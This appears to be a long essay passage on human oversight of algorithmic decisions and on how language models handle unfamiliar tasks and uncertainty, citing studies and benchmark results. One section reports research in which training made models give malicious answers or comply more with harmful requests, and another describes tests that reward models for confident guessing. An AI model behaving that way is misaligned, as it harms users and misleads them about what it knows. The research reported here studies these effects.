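The most encouraging evidence comes from a computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on a telephone hotline decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate, with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20 based on county records. For a time, the system calculated some of the inputs wrongly and showed staff incorrect scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when an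 override needed a supervisor's approval.

Nobody had planned for this fault or warned the staff about it, so it resembles an unforeseen situation more closely than the bail cases do. The staff had also heard the caller's account, which the score didn't use. But the families and allegations were of familiar kinds, and experienced staff knew roughly what score to expect. Noticing that a score doesn't fit an ordinary case is easier than judging a kind of case that nobody has seen. Staff rejected wrong scores more often than correct ones, but they may not have caught most of the wrong ones.

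### Admissions officers and two equally good models

Staff can also protect decisions from a model's arbitrary features by giving its score little weight. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested this at a selective American university in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* They trained two models to predict admission, one on the previous year's applicants and the other on the previous two years'. The models were about equally accurate, but their scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, differed for 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. The officers did not know which model it came from and saw no measure of its uncertainty.

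Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an increase of about one point would raise an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter. The data are compatible with an effect of that size, so the experiment is better evidence against a large effect than against a modest one.

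The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and may have formed their own view of each applicant. The experiment can't show whether that view was better than the score, because admissions decisions have no agreed right answer. It also can't distinguish officers who recognised a misleading score from those who paid little attention to any score, and so would have ignored accurate ones too.

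### Knowing more and predicting worse

*Auditing for Human Expertise*, by Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), shows that an expert whose overrides do harm may still know something the program doesn't. The researchers studied 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with bleeding in the gut. Doctors had to admit each patient or send them home. A standard risk score, calculated from nine recorded facts such as pulse and blood pressure, also predicts who needs admission. The researchers counted a patient as needing admission if they required urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days.

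| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Decisions that were right | Patients needing admission who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the doctors chose | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Those with a score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Those with a score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors had the lowest overall accuracy, mainly because they admitted almost everyone. That may be sensible when a patient wrongly sent home could die, but admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been nearly as safe and would have sent home more of the patients who didn't need admission.

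Alur and colleagues tested whether the doctors knew anything useful beyond the nine facts by pairing patients for whom all nine were identical. Any program that uses only those facts must treat both patients in a pair alike. The researchers swapped the doctors' two decisions in randomly chosen pairs, recounted the errors, and repeated this 1,000 times. If the doctors had no other useful information, the swapped decisions should be about as good as the real ones.

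In one run with 1,000 identical pairs, swapping the doctors' two decisions could change the number of errors in only 44. In these pairs, the doctors admitted one patient and discharged the other, and exactly one of the two needed admission. The doctors chose the right patient to admit in 42 pairs and the wrong one in 2, whereas guessing would have given about 22 of each. They must have been using information that the nine facts left out. For example, a patient may have mentioned taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but do not count towards the score.

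The test assumes that the doctors' decisions did not affect the outcomes. That is not quite true here, because a patient has to be in hospital to receive urgent treatment there. The bias is probably limited, since a different specialist usually decided on the treatment.

An invented example shows how an expert can have extra information and still predict worse. Suppose a patient's risk is the sum of a recorded part, which is −9, −3, 3 or 9, and an unrecorded part, which is −1 or 1. A program that sees only the recorded part predicts that number and is always off by 1. The doctor sees both parts but judges crudely, counting each as 1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative, then adding them. If the parts are 9 and 1, the true risk is 10, the program predicts 9 and the doctor predicts 2. The doctor is always off by at least 2, so she is less accurate than the program for every patient. But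 anyone who has both predictions can work out the true risk exactly. The program's 9 is the recorded part, which accounts for one point of the doctor's 2. The other point means that the unrecorded part is 1, so the total is 10.

Such a doctor's opinion is most useful as one more input to the prediction, whereas an override discards the program's number. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, looked for cases where adding the opinion would help, using 500 chest X-rays that eight programs and three radiologists had checked for collapsed lungs. Overall, the radiologists were about as accurate as the programs. All eight programs reported a collapse on 148 of the X-rays, and for those X-rays the radiologists' answers contained information that the programs' answers did not.

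But overriding the programs would have gained almost nothing. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. The first radiologist correctly ruled out a collapse in 18 of the 42 but also ruled it out in 17 of the 106, so following her would have given one more right answer than following the programs. Following the second would have corrected 20 answers and made 29 right ones wrong, and following the third would have corrected 8 and made 7 wrong. The first radiologist's opinion could still help a doctor decide who needs another scan, because patients had a collapsed lung 79% of the time when she saw one and 49% of the time when she didn't.

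### Advisers who act on what they learn

The test is harder to interpret when experts try to change an outcome as well as predict it. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of the test to college advisers at Georgia State University, who used software that flags students at risk. The researchers could not obtain the software's past predictions, so they could not count overrides. Instead, they examined whether the advisers' actions were related to how students with similar records later did.

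Five of the twenty kinds of action passed the test, including recommending a schedule and helping with a degree plan. These five kinds made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions the advisers logged, so the researchers estimate that two in three actions plausibly resulted from expertise. The estimate is generous because it counts every action of these five kinds.

Three of the five kinds were associated with worse results afterwards. The advisers may have recognised students in trouble whom the records didn't identify, or their advice may have done harm. Schechtman and colleagues prove that researchers cannot answer such questions from records of actions and outcomes alone, so they also read the advisers' notes. One adviser had learned that a student's medical condition made long walks impossible, and drew up a schedule with classrooms close together. Notes like this support the explanation that advisers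 recognised trouble the records didn't show, although the advisers chose what to write down.

The advising programme as a whole raised grades and graduation rates in a randomised trial at eleven institutions, but Georgia State was the only one with a significant benefit. What its advisers did well was not easy to reproduce elsewhere.

### Why averages favour the formula

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that the contests between experts and formulas since Meehl's time have favoured the formula almost by definition, because each side must choose from a few possible answers, uses the same recorded facts, and is scored by its average over many cases.

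If 70 of 100 patients with identical records will recover, a formula that predicts recovery for all of them gets 70 right. A clinician who treats each patient as unique might predict recovery for 70 and no recovery for 30. If she has no information beyond the records, she can expect to get 49 of the first group and 9 of the second right, for a total of 58. No method that uses only the records can expect to do better than predicting the more common outcome in each group of patients with identical records. The best rule therefore comes from counting past outcomes, as long as the future resembles the past.

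The argument no longer applies to a clinician who has learned something the record omits, such as a broken leg, because she can use it to divide the group further. Meehl accepted this possibility but wanted to score her special insights by their average success too. Recht argues that this choice of score largely determines the result of the comparison.

Changing how mistakes are scored would not necessarily favour experts. If a hospital counted a missed emergency as a hundred ordinary mistakes, a formula could minimise that weighted total, provided there were past emergencies in the data. For a case with no precedent, this argument gives neither the formula nor the expert an advantage, unless the expert has other knowledge that applies.

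### Rules for handing cases over

Engineers have tried to avoid bad overrides by having the program select which cases a person sees. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, published the basic rule in 1957 and developed it further in 1970. Under this rule, the program refers a case to a person when the probability that its best answer is wrong is greater than the penalty for a referral divided by the penalty for an error. If a referral carries a fifth of the penalty of an error, the program should answer when its best answer is at least 80% likely to be right and refer the case otherwise.

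This reject option doesn't depend on how good the person is. Suppose a program is right about 60% of blurred X-rays and 90% of X-rays that show metal implants, while a doctor is right about 55% and 97%. With a threshold of 80%, Chow's rule sends the doctor the blurred X-rays, which she reads less accurately than the program, and leaves the program the ones with implants, which she would read more accurately. In 2018 David Madras and colleagues proposed "learning to defer", in which the system also trains on the expert's past decisions and learns to hand over cases where the expert is likely to do better. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, applied a related method to the patients with bleeding in the gut. It sorts them into seven groups within which simple formulas can hardly distinguish one patient from another. A hospital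 can then check, for each group, whether the doctors' opinions help and decide whether to ask for them.

These methods divide ordinary work sensibly, but they can fail on a new kind of case. Chow's rule needs the true probability of being right. If the insect classifier gives a twig a 99% probability of being a caddisfly, it will not refer the twig to an entomologist. Learning to defer needs a record of how the program and the expert did on similar cases. Without one, the system will treat the new case like whichever familiar cases it seems to resemble.

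Novelty detection can help, but it misses many unfamiliar inputs. The alternative is for a person to watch every case and step in when something looks strange, but Bainbridge had already described how operators lose the practice they need to do this.

### Laws that require a person

Many governments require a person to oversee their algorithms. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and found three approaches: restricting decisions that are "solely" automated, requiring that officials keep their discretion, and requiring that oversight be "meaningful".

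Green objects that most evidence shows people cannot do what these policies require. People tend to defer to automated systems even after being trained and explicitly told to check them. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. London police officers considered a live face-recognition system's matches correct about three times as often as they were. Judges depart from risk scores more readily, but often to detain people whose scores favour release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same score.

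His second objection is that the policies make flawed algorithms acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a commercial risk score in sentencing, partly because they could still disagree with it. Green replies that if the court did not trust the score on its own, it had little evidence for trusting it in the hands of a judge. Oversight also shifts blame from the agency that bought the system to the official using it.

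Some guidance goes further and treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that oversight is not meaningful. This could do harm, because if an algorithm is usually right, officials who feel obliged to reject some of its answers may mostly reject correct ones.

One reply to Green is that some officials do correct errors, as the hotline staff in Allegheny County did. According to Lee and colleagues, another study there found that the staff's decisions reduced the gap between Black and white children's rates of selection for investigation from 20% to 9%. Green himself cites the evidence about faulty scores but regards it as an exception. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price wrote in 2023 that a person may be involved for purposes other than accuracy, such as explaining decisions, treating people with dignity or taking over when the system breaks down. They argue that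 lawmakers should specify which of these roles they intend, since each needs different skills and support.

Green agrees that algorithms cannot adapt to novel circumstances, so he does not want governments to rely on them alone either. He proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it publish evidence that its form of oversight works, and that the public be able to reject the plan. Such evidence is hard to get for rare situations because there are few past cases to study. An agency could plant errors and see who notices, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, but this would only measure how well staff catch the kinds of error the agency had anticipated.

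## Language models on tasks unlike their training data, from 2020 on

Nobody can list everything that goes into the language models behind chatbots, as a welfare agency can for its risk score, because developers train them on trillions of words from websites, books and computer code. Training adjusts a model's weights until it gives a high probability to each next token of this text, where a token is a word or part of one. The finished model answers a question by producing one token after another. The training text touches on nearly everything people have written about, so it is hard to find a task that is certainly new to the model.

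A test question can be absent from a model's training data even when the data contains many similar questions. In 2020 OpenAI showed its model GPT-3 a few worked examples of three-digit addition and then tested it on 2,000 other sums. It got about 80% right. The researchers found only 17 of the sums in the training text, so GPT-3 can't have memorised most of its answers. But the text did contain a great deal of other arithmetic. GPT-3 got only 9% of five-digit additions right.

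Searching the training text for test questions does not reliably show whether a model has seen them. OpenAI tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. In 2023 Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a fairly small model on reworded and translated test questions. The usual search for matching phrases did not detect these questions, and the model's scores rivalled those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

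Researchers have therefore used less direct methods. Some change a familiar task so that the usual answer is wrong. Others write new questions and keep them private, or train a small model from scratch on data they made themselves.

### Familiar tasks with the rules changed

In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested language models on eleven common tasks and on altered, "counterfactual" versions of each. One altered task was addition in base 9, which has no digit 9, so that 27 + 62 makes 100. Another was judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. The team also asked simple questions to check that the models could follow the change. GPT-4 was nearly always right in base 10 and much worse in base 9. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often write about, than in bases 9 and 11. On most altered tasks it still did better than guessing, so some of what it had learned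 carried over.

Thomas McCoy and colleagues found in the same year that even the likelihood of the answer affected accuracy. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which each letter stood for the one 13 places along in the alphabet. It decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was a probable sentence, but 13% when it was an improbable string of words, although the decoding steps were the same. In 2024 the team repeated the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It did far better, but it was still more accurate when the answer was a probable sentence.

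Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell (2024) tested people and language models on alphabet puzzles. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" should become "i j k m". They then swapped some letters of the alphabet and showed the new order. With b and u exchanged, the letter after t is b, so "q r s t" becomes "q r s b". People did about as well as before, but the models got worse as the alphabet became more scrambled.

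Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied that these puzzles also require counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which the models did badly for other reasons. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code solved such puzzles about as well as people did. If Webb, Holyoak and Lu are right, the models could form the analogy but could not keep track of the letters. An altered task is often harder as well as less familiar. Most people, for example, are also slower and less accurate at arithmetic in base 9. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the cause was difficulty or unfamiliarity.

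In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems to match GSM8K, a well-known public set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and kept them private. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, though the best models scored almost the same on both. The drops tended to be larger for models that were better at reproducing GSM8K problems.

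Researchers at Apple then added irrelevant details to maths word problems. In one, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Such details lowered one model's accuracy by about 65 percentage points and that of o1-preview, the strongest model tested, by about 17. Children make a similar mistake. Around 1980, French researchers told 97 pupils how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked them the captain's age, and 76 of them calculated an answer from the numbers.

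### Small models trained on known data

In August 2025 Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They chose all the training data for their small models, so they knew what the models had seen. The models learned to transform short strings of letters. One operation replaced each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so that ABCD became NOPQ, and another rotated the string, so that ABCD became DABC. The training examples showed the steps for some combinations of operations.

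The models' accuracy was almost perfect on familiar combinations of operations and close to zero on new ones. Models trained only on four-letter strings also failed on shorter and longer ones, often adding or dropping letters to reach the usual length. Sometimes a model wrote the wrong steps but still produced the right string, because the two operations give the same result in either order. A little training on a new combination restored accuracy. The researchers concluded that the models were imitating patterns in the training data when they wrote out their steps, and called the apparent reasoning a mirage.

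Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, replied that the experiment could provide little evidence about commercial models. The main model had well under a million parameters, and the task required no reasoning, only applying the named operations in order. Larger models try several approaches, detect mistakes and start again. Zhao's team reported the same pattern in models of other sizes, but all were much smaller than the models people use. The experiment shows that a model can learn to write convincing steps without learning a procedure that works elsewhere, but it doesn't show whether training on much more varied material changes this.

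Even a tiny network can learn a procedure, not just a table of answers. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied one that added numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained on 30% of them. It first memorised these, and started to get the rest right only after much more training. By examining its weights, the researchers found that it turned each number into angles and combined them using trigonometry, a method that works for every pair. However, the unseen sums were a random sample of the same 12,769, and the network had no input for the number 114.

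### The case against prediction

By 2025 critics were using results like these to argue that language models cannot go far beyond their training data. *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, a column that year in *Communications of the ACM*, makes a careful version of this argument. It accepts that programs beat people at recurring, well-defined predictions with plenty of data, but objects to extending this to new situations, because a program's outputs depend on past data and it has "no mechanism for making predictions or generating unique outputs well beyond its training data".

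They contrast this with what they call counter-to-data reasoning, in which people doubt evidence that looks conclusive, form a theory of why it is misleading, and experiment to produce new evidence. In the mid-2000s, for example, investors and hotel experts saw no sign that travellers would pay to stay in strangers' homes. Airbnb's founders reasoned that the obstacle was trust and tested ways to overcome it. The column also cites a study in which venture capital investors who relied on data analysis favoured start-ups that resembled earlier ones and were less likely to become major successes.

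One successful company that experts had dismissed doesn't show how often people who ignore the data are right, just as Petrov's false alarm doesn't show how often people are right to overrule computers. The argument's better point is that no analysis of old records can replace a missing experiment. But that applies to people as much as to programs, so it favours people only if programs can't experiment.

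The columnists cite the scrambled alphabets and a puzzle about Alice, who has four brothers and one sister, as evidence that programs fail on new tasks. Many models answered that Alice's brother has one sister, which leaves out Alice herself. The columnists give most weight to the ARC puzzles, which François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. The columnists write that people still significantly outperformed every algorithm, including o3, which OpenAI had announced in December 2024.

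The columnists' claim that people do better than language models was already doubtful for the original ARC-AGI puzzles. A preview version of o3 scored 76% on an unpublished set, and 88% when it used far more computing. Solim LeGris and colleagues had found that people solved about 64% of a public set on average, though the comparison is rough because the two sets are not identical. The columnists were clearly right at the time about ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from March 2025.

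### What happened to the ARC scores

On ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, scored 92.5%.

In March 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, released ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two versions as tests of passive intelligence, because the solver gets all the evidence at the start. The third consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does and how to win, and the score depends on how efficiently it plays. People can solve every game, but the best score by a language model at release was 0.50%.

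Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize also reports that Astra described the games as logical rules and made up a shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves.

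These scores are poor evidence for a fixed barrier at the edge of the training data. The columnists had qualified their claim with "at least for now", but they explained the low scores by arguing that the programs lack any mechanism for new problems, which gave no reason to expect such a rise. ARC-AGI-3 even required a small version of an ability they reserved for people, since a player has to experiment to get the data it needs.

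The games are still much simpler than starting a company. ARC Prize points out that their rules are fixed, nothing in them happens by chance, and each has a definite goal. The foundation had said at the release that a perfect score would not prove that a system could learn everything a person can, and it did not claim that Astra could. The 99.9% run cost almost $19,000, while ARC Prize estimates that the electricity a person's brain uses costs less than a tenth of a cent per game.

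By late November 2026, the rankings in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site, included newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra. These rankings are based on which answers users prefer, so they can't extend the ARC series.

A model that does well on a new game may still fail at a long task of a familiar kind. In the same month, the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a test of work in eleven fields, from chip design to law, with up to eight hours for each task. The best model completed 12% of the tasks and Astra completed 9.6%, according to Tamindir's Turkish news report *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Astra came first when SemiAnalysis excluded three fields in which safety filters had held it back. Every model scored zero in law. Much has been written about law, so a lack of similar training text is probably not the only reason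 for the failures. Many tasks required the model to find what it needed among thousands of files.

### One model with two scores

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% came from the harness, the software that sends each screen of the game to the model and carries out its moves. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its reasoning from earlier moves, and compaction condenses the conversation when it gets long.

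The two headline scores also came from different settings for how much the model reasons. ARC Prize's figures allow a comparison at the same setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

Going from medium to maximum effort added 24 points when the model kept only its notes, but 0.2 points when it kept its reasoning. This is probably because a player who doesn't yet understand a game can't tell which observations will matter later, so its notes leave some of them out. More reasoning per move would make up for part of that loss.

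OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retained reasoning and compaction roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. With these settings, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public table had got past the first. OpenAI was testing its own model, but ARC Prize's later figures for Astra show an effect in the same direction.

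OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the higher figure in its summary and describes the test as saturated. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, because it tests all their models the same way. The other harness seems fairer for deciding whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, because it lets the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, as a person taking the test would.

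### Why the scores rose

One explanation for how language models handle tasks unlike their training data is learning within the prompt. A model's weights don't change while it is in use, but each token it produces depends on everything before it, including examples, instructions and the results of its own actions. New data can enter this way, so it is wrong to say without qualification that a model works only from past data.

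Experiments with small models suggest the limits of such learning. In 2023 Allan Raventós and colleagues trained models to infer a hidden formula from examples in the prompt. Models trained on only a few formulas treated every new formula as one of those few. Models trained on enough different formulas handled new ones about as well as a standard statistical method, but all the formulas were of one type. When Steve Yadlowsky and colleagues trained a model on straight-line relations and on waves, it could learn either from a prompt but failed on mixtures of the two. If this explanation is right, a model should handle a new task that gives it feedback and belongs to a broad family it has trained on, but should treat anything stranger as something familiar.

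A second explanation is that models search through many possible answers. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs for each of the original ARC puzzles and kept those that reproduced the example grids. This method solved about half of a public set on which GPT-4o had scored 9% when it answered directly. If one program in 1,000 is right, 8,000 attempts will almost certainly include a right one, but the chance falls to about 8% if only one in 100,000 is right. Models that reason at length do something similar when they propose a rule, test it on the examples and try another.

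Search should therefore help with a new task whenever the model can occasionally produce the right answer and can easily check it. ARC puzzles come with examples to check against, though several rules may fit them, as "green" and "grue" both fit the emeralds. Petrov had no such examples, and a forecaster facing the first storm of its kind has none until the storm has passed.

Reinforcement learning makes a model produce useful lines of reasoning more often. Developers have the model attempt problems that a computer can mark, such as mathematics and programming, and adjust its weights in favour of the attempts that succeeded. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this had raised one model's score on a mathematics competition from 16% to 71%. Researchers disagree about whether the model learns anything new. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that the original models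 solved at least as many problems as the retrained ones when both had hundreds of attempts, so the training had mostly made existing solutions easier to find. A team at the chip company Nvidia replied that longer training on more varied problems produced solutions the original model never found. If Yue's group is right, reinforcement learning will help only with new tasks that the original model could already solve occasionally. The Nvidia team's results, if they hold, would mean that it can also help with other new tasks, at least those that a computer can mark.

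Tools can turn an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. A model that adds badly in base 9 may still write a program that adds correctly in any base, just as code helped GPT-4 with the scrambled alphabets. This should work for a new task that somebody can state precisely, but it helps much less when the difficulty is deciding what the task is.

The last explanation is that developers may have widened the training data until it covered the test. OpenAI trained the preview version of o3 on most of the public ARC training puzzles. In December 2025 ARC Prize reported that Google's Gemini 3 had used the correct colours for ARC's numbered squares although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, so its training data must have included such puzzles. Developers can cover the test without seeing the private puzzles by training on thousands of similar ones, just as training on heavy rain elsewhere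 in the world prepared GraphCast for Dubai. If this were the full explanation, scores should fall sharply whenever the format of the test changes.

Scores fell sharply with each new version of ARC, but ARC Prize designs each version to expose what current systems can't do, so the first scores would be low on any explanation. Comparing Astra's results under the two harnesses is more informative, because its weights and training were the same in both. Something it worked out during the games must account for the difference between 54.8% and 99.9% at the same setting. Earlier practice on similar games may still have helped it learn these so quickly. A cleaner test would use a new format on the day it appeared, with models that had finished training beforehand.

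### A Toyota in a car park

In 2026, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler's small *DrivingBench* trial tested language models on a task that few developers are likely to have prepared for. They gave four general-purpose models control of a real Toyota Corolla on a course marked out with cones, while a person sat ready to brake. Each model had up to three attempts in one continuous conversation, so it could use what had happened earlier.

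| Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 100% | not needed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 45% |
| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 6% |

The figures show how far along the course each attempt got. Astra's successful run covered 135 metres in 5 minutes and 22 seconds, an average of about 1.5 kilometres per hour.

Auto.cz's *Obecná AI poprvé odřídila skutečné auto do cíle*, a Czech report on the trial, describes what changed between Astra's two runs. On the first, Astra sped up to 1.5 metres per second on a straight and reacted too late to the next bend. On the second, it limited its speed commands to 0.8 metres per second and began to turn earlier. This looks like learning within the prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol invented a rule that the colour of a cone showed which side of the track it marked. The model got no further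 on any attempt, although it scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2.

The models' training text must have included many descriptions of cars, steering and braking distances, but driving through camera images and typed commands was probably new to them. Openpilot, an existing driver-assistance program, converted their commands into steering and braking. There were eleven runs on a single course, so luck may explain some of the differences. Nobody moved the cones after Astra succeeded, so we can't tell from the trial whether it had learned to drive the car or only to get round that course.

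### Trained behaviour in new settings

A model may also behave differently in a new setting while remaining capable. Developers train models to be helpful and cautious on a limited set of conversations and rely on this behaviour to carry over to others, but what a model learns can carry over in unintended ways. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure computer code began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

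Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested how predictable such effects are. They raised 24 traits, such as cooperation, spitefulness and power-seeking, one at a time in three models, and each time measured all the others. They used four methods: an instruction, a few examples in the prompt, training on 50 example answers, and reinforcement learning. On average, the other traits moved about a quarter as far as the targeted one.

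Training a model on examples of cooperation had some unwelcome side effects. It made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests, by 0.84 standard deviations on the study's scale. It also made the model less agreeable, whereas cooperative people tend to be more agreeable. Side effects also depended on the training method. Training on example answers and reinforcement learning for the same traits produced side effects with a correlation of only 0.42. Knowing which behaviour a model was trained to show is therefore not enough to predict how it will behave elsewhere.

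Doing the same training on other models gave the best forecast of the side effects of training on examples, with a correlation of 0.71 between forecast and result. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts, based only on a description of the experiment, had a correlation of about 0.35. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination once and used another language model to score the answers, so some of the unpredictability may be measurement noise. They also asked the three models how training on one trait would change their own behaviour on another. The models predicted the direction correctly 60% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude's best set of forecasts.

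## Whether language models can tell that they do not know, from 2022 on

People who use a chatbot need some indication of whether its answer is likely to be wrong, and they rarely need it to predict how more training would change its behaviour.

### Three ways to read a model's confidence

One way to measure a model's confidence is to look up the probability it gave to the tokens of its answer. This works best when the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. In free text, a model may divide its probability for George Washington between "Washington", "George Washington" and longer phrases, so the probability of any one phrase understates its confidence in that answer. Some companies also don't release the full probabilities.

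Another method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong. The disagreement shows that the model was guessing. In 2023 Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues improved this method by grouping answers that mean the same thing before measuring how much they vary. But the method misses errors that a model repeats consistently, so a model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia ten times out of ten will look certain.

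The last method is to ask the model how confident it is. This is the easiest method for most users, but the reply is itself generated text and may not match the probabilities behind the answer. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) report that the uncertainty leading models express in words largely fails to match their uncertainty as measured in other ways.

### Lettered options and "none of the above"

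In an early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They gave the models questions with lettered options and recorded the probability each model assigned to each letter. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt.

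When the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", the models' accuracy and calibration both became significantly worse. "None of the above" is often the correct answer in an unfamiliar situation. The people who put too few car faults under "all other problems" had a similar difficulty.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained an extra output to estimate, before the model answered a question, whether it would get it right. They trained one version only on trivia, then tested it on arithmetic, computer code and the last words of stories. This version still gave higher estimates to questions the model could answer than to ones it couldn't, but its estimates on these new tasks were poorly calibrated.

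The multiple-choice result held for models trained only to predict text. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4's confidence on a large set of exam questions differed from its accuracy by less than one percentage point on average before the company trained it for conversation, and by about seven points afterwards. Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar worsening in Anthropic's conversational models and largely corrected it with temperature scaling. The result is a poor guide to the confidence chatbots express in writing, which later studies usually found to be too high.

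### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training produces false answers and that ordinary tests then reward them. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. They prove that, under certain conditions, the share of such facts that a model trained only to predict text gets wrong should be at least the share that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many never appear, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect to find new ones.

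Developers then refine the model, partly to reduce such errors, but they judge it mainly by tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". On such a test, a model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. If the test took away a point for each wrong answer, guessing would score 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. Guessing would then beat abstaining only when the chance of being right was above 50%, or above 75% if the penalty were three points.

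In a post published with the paper, OpenAI compared two of its smaller models on hard factual questions. The last two columns show each model's score out of 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with no penalty | Score with one point lost per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

A table that ranks models by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many false answers. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the best-known tests. They doubt that a few separate tests that measure false answers would have much effect while most tests still reward guessing.

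Penalising wrong answers can discourage a model from answering when its confidence is low. It won't stop the model from giving a wrong answer that it holds with 99% confidence, unless the penalty is very large. If a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns none, the expected score for answering is positive unless the penalty is at least 99 points. Better scoring therefore can't replace sensitivity, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

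### Asking commercial models whether they know

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked three commercial models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, asked whether they knew the answers. The published rates imply the following results for every 1,000 questions.

| Model | Wrong answers | Wrong answers to questions it claimed not to know | Right answers to questions it claimed not to know |
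|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 148 | 34 | 40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73 | 8 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68 | 32 | 146 |

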